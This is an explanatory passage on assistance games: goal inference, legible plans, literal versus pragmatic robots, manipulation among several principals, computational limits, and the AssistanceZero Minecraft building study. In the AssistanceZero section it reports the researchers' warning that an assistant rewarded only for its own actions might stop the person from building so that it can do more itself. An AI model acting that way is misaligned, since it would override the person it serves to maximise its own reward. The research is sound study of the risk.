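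Suppose that a helper on the small map sees the traveller's first step and guesses the destination, and that a correct guess saves the traveller 3, for example because the helper has a book ready. The Bakery and the Library are equally likely, and β = 1. If travellers ignore the helper, a traveller to the Library takes the tram with probability 0.27, so the probability of the Bakery after a tram ride is 0.79, as before.

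A traveller who knows about the helper also considers what it will guess. Walking to the Library now has a net cost of 4 − 3 = 1, while the tram route's cost stays at 5 because taking it would lead the helper to guess the Bakery. The probability that a traveller going to the Library takes the tram falls to 0.02. A helper that expects this gives the Bakery a probability of 0.98 after a tram ride. The same action on the same map is now stronger evidence because the traveller chose it with the helper in mind.

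Hidden-goal models remain useful when the person is busy with their own task. In *NOPA* (2023), a home assistant infers another agent's goal from that agent's past actions. The assistant scores a state by the probability that it satisfies the goal, minus a penalty for the assistant's own action.

A helper that is still unsure of the goal also needs a rule for acting. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two rules. The helper can take the action with the lowest expected cost over all the likely goals, or it can pick one goal at random, weighted by probability, and work towards it. Minimising expected cost is safer when the best plan for one goal would make another unreachable, for example by using up the only key. But in one problem where the system had inferred the wrong goal, minimising expected cost failed,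 while picking a goal at random sometimes helped by chance.

### Legible plans

Teaching with a single plan means choosing a plan that an observer can easily recognise. Researchers call such plans *legible*, and have mostly studied the reverse case, in which a robot acts and a person has to recognise its goal. For example, a robot arm might reach for one of two cups along a curve, so that a person can see early which cup it will take. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* cites user studies in which people preferred working with robots that moved this way.

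The paper defines a plan's legibility by how close a goal recogniser would come to giving the true goal a probability of 1. A designer can average this score over the plan's steps, and give the early steps more weight if the observer needs to know the goal quickly. To find a legible plan, the software generates several different plans for the same goal, scores each one and picks the best. It has to score them using the observer's idea of the environment, since a plan that is clear on the robot's map may be confusing on the observer's.

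Making a plan legible may add no cost, add some cost or be impossible. On the small map, the direct walk to the Library is both the lowest-cost plan and the clearest. Once the Pharmacy opens, a traveller to the Bakery has no clear first step, because taking the tram is consistent with either shop and walking suggests the Library. If the city added a direct bus to the Bakery at a cost of 5, which is 1 more than the tram route, the traveller could reveal the destination immediately by taking it. For a legible planner, a designer must decide how much extra cost is acceptable. In an assistance game, the shared reward determines this, and the traveller takes the bus only if the helper's earlier response is worth more than 1.

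### Turning equally good actions into signals

Some actions can clearly signal the person's objective without reducing the reward. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The "wide" shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

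Suppose that the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, and the person wants the wide shape and places a block at the side. A *literal* robot assumes that the person ignores it. Someone who wants the tall shape would place the block at the side half of the time, since both positions are correct, so the probability of the wide shape becomes

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it places its block on top. If the person had placed a block on top, the robot would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape. The person therefore can't get the wide shape, whatever they do. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below 1/3, even if the robot assumes that people are perfectly rational.

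A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person is trying to inform a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. With β = 1, the literal robot places its block at the side with probability 0.34 after seeing a block at the side, and 0.88 after seeing one on top. Someone who wants the tall shape should therefore start on top, which earns an average of 1.76 instead of 1.32. The pragmatic robot concludes that someone who starts at the side wants the wide shape, and completes it.

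Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning solves the game exactly if two conditions hold. The best signals for different goals must be different actions, and no signal may reduce the reward that the team could earn if the robot knew the goal. Checking both conditions takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. In most tasks, an informative action reduces this reward or one action is the best signal for several goals, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

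The result also assumes that the person reasons almost perfectly. With β = 1 for the person as well, the pragmatic robot would assign the wide shape a probability of 0.31 after seeing a block at the side, and it would build the wrong shape. With β = 5, the probability would be 0.71.

### When the person is not teaching

A robot that treats a person's actions as teaching can misread someone who is just doing the task. Suppose one person in five wants the wide shape, and everyone is perfectly rational except that they may ignore the robot. The table shows how often the team builds the right shape.

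| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| The person ignores the robot | 80% | 60% |
| The person teaches | 80% | 100% |

The figure is 60% because people who want the tall shape and ignore the robot place their block at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot takes that placement as a request for the wide shape.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this order holds in every game where both players share the same payoff. Write U for the team's payoff. Then

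U(teaches, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaches, literal) ≥ U(ignores, literal) ≥ U(ignores, pragmatic).

Each step follows from a definition. A pragmatic robot is the best partner for a person who teaches. A person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who ignores it, and a literal robot is the best partner for a person who ignores the robot. So if the designer may be wrong about whether the person is teaching, it is safer to assume that they are not.

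They then checked this with demonstrations Ho and colleagues collected from 60 people in 2016. Participants moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points, across tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points per tile, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration, and also earned the learner's points. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and to walk over safe tiles repeatedly.

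As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. With people who were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. The theorem implies that the pragmatic robot should do better with teachers, but only if they teach the way its model of teaching assumes. That model came from cognitive science, and its parameters had been chosen to fit these same demonstrations.

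Milli and Dragan suggest that people differ in how much they teach and that this variation hurts the pragmatic robot more, and they found some evidence for this. Estimating how much each person was teaching did not help. They also found that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead the robot to worse conclusions about the reward. They suggest building simple robots that people find easy to teach, rather than robots that make more elaborate assumptions.

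Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do and therefore gives them more control, even if its model of them is wrong. In the block example, a person who knows how the pragmatic robot interprets their actions can always get the shape they want, which isn't possible with the literal robot. This argument is good for users who have time to learn the robot's conventions but weaker for first-time users. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in calculations, not on people.

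### When the true reward is missing

Teaching doesn't help if the machine has ruled out what the person wants, just as a goal recogniser can't identify a goal that isn't on its list. In the office game, suppose θ = 0.9 but the machine considers only values between 0 and 0.4. For every θ in that range, 90 staples are the best batch, so the machine makes staples whatever the person does. Those staples are worth 9 to the person, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 81.

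The machine could at least detect that something is wrong, because nobody with θ below 0.4 would make two paperclips. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention that when a person's action is very unlikely under every goal, a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. Stopping prevents a large mistake, but the machine still needs a larger set of possible rewards before it can help. However, a person who wants rubber bands and can only make paperclips and staples may never do anything that looks unusual.

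### Several people with different wishes

When a machine works for several people, one of them can gain by exaggerating their preferences when teaching it. Suppose two people share the office machine and each tells it their θ. Their true values are 0.6 and 0.3, and the machine maximises the sum of their rewards. If both are honest, the average θ is 0.45 and the machine makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to each person. If the second person claims a θ of 0.1, the average falls to 0.35 and the machine makes 90 staples. These are worth 63 to the second person and 36 to the first, so the second person gains even though the total falls from 100 to 99.

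Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that this problem is general. When people care mainly about what the machine will do later, and the machine doesn't choose at random, Allan Gibbard's theorem applies. It implies that each person has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if the machine chooses between just two outcomes or one person decides alone.

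In one constructed example, two simulated people each showed a robot one path through a small grid, and the robot applied maximum-entropy IRL to both paths together. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two wanted similar things, but did better with a misleading path that exaggerated their own preferences when the two wanted different things.

Fickinger and colleagues find that people have less incentive to mislead when they demonstrate a preference than when they simply state it, because someone who pretends to want staples has to spend time making them. In their proposed scheme, the robot decides who controls it next and uses what it sees to choose actions that benefit the whole group.

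### What it costs to compute

The imaginary coordinator makes the game easier to solve, but not easy. At each step, it must choose a rule that gives the person an action for every possible θ. With |A_H| actions for the person, |A_R| for the machine and |Θ| possible parameters, it has

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

options. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of cooking. Each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options at each step. With ten recipes, it would have about 4.2 million.

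Malik and colleagues' solution relies on the person knowing θ. A plan for the machine specifies how it would respond to each of the person's actions, so the software can calculate the person's best action for each value of θ and ignore all other rules for how the person might act. This leaves only the machine's four actions to choose from, and Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal. The software can also replace the person's best action with Boltzmann-rational choices, so the person no longer has to act perfectly.

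A person who can teach may take actions that would be inefficient if they were alone but give the machine more information about their goal. Suppose a sandwich and a soup both need bread, but only the soup needs tomatoes. If someone who wants soup always starts with tomatoes, the machine can infer that a person who starts with bread wants a sandwich.

Some of the difficulty remains with any algorithm. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the person has a new preference and takes one action. The machine sees the action, responds, and learns the reward they both receive. To do well, they need a code in which each of the person's actions stands for certain preferences and leads to a suitable response. With only 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player,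 there are 5¹⁵ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion.

A code works like a menu, since each of the person's actions leads to one response and the person picks the best combination for the preference they have. The more useful combinations the menu already has, the less another one adds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use these diminishing returns to find a good code quickly. They prove that the team's average reward eventually reaches at least

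1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. The average shortfall from this level shrinks as T^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on how sequences of the person's actions translate into policies for the machine, it shrinks as T^(−1/2), and 4 times as many rounds are enough.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game unless RP = NP, a mathematical claim that most computer scientists believe is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and particular games can be much easier, as the block example shows. The 63% guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm that changes its code only rarely, so that the machine can keep up, and it requires that the sequence of preferences not depend on what the machine does. Ananthakrishnan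 and colleagues show that learning has fundamental limits if preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

### Building houses together

Earlier experiments with assistance games usually had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a much larger game, in which a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of blocks. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1 point.

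A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses are wrong, so doing nothing looks like the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated prediction from choosing what to do. They trained a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. The table shows averages with a simulated person.

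| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

That version of PPO counted only the reward from the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it can do more itself.

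The assistant also needed a realistic model of the person. Simulated people trained to maximise reward built about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people built 25%. Models that only imitated recorded players were too slow, reaching 41% after ten minutes compared with 80% for real people. A model that combined imitation with planning reached 75%. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst when tested with the other simulated people, although one of those reward-maximising models was approximately Boltzmann-rational.

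Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers: the AssistanceZero assistant, an assistant that had learned to imitate a human helper, and an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's usefulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

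The study shows that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals, at least when the person has a clear plan and every block is either right or wrong. It is weaker evidence about teaching, because the simulated person followed a fixed policy during training and never adapted to the assistant. This made the training problem closer to Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model than to the full game between two decision-makers. The assistant learned to interpret ordinary building and corrections, not demonstrations designed to teach it.
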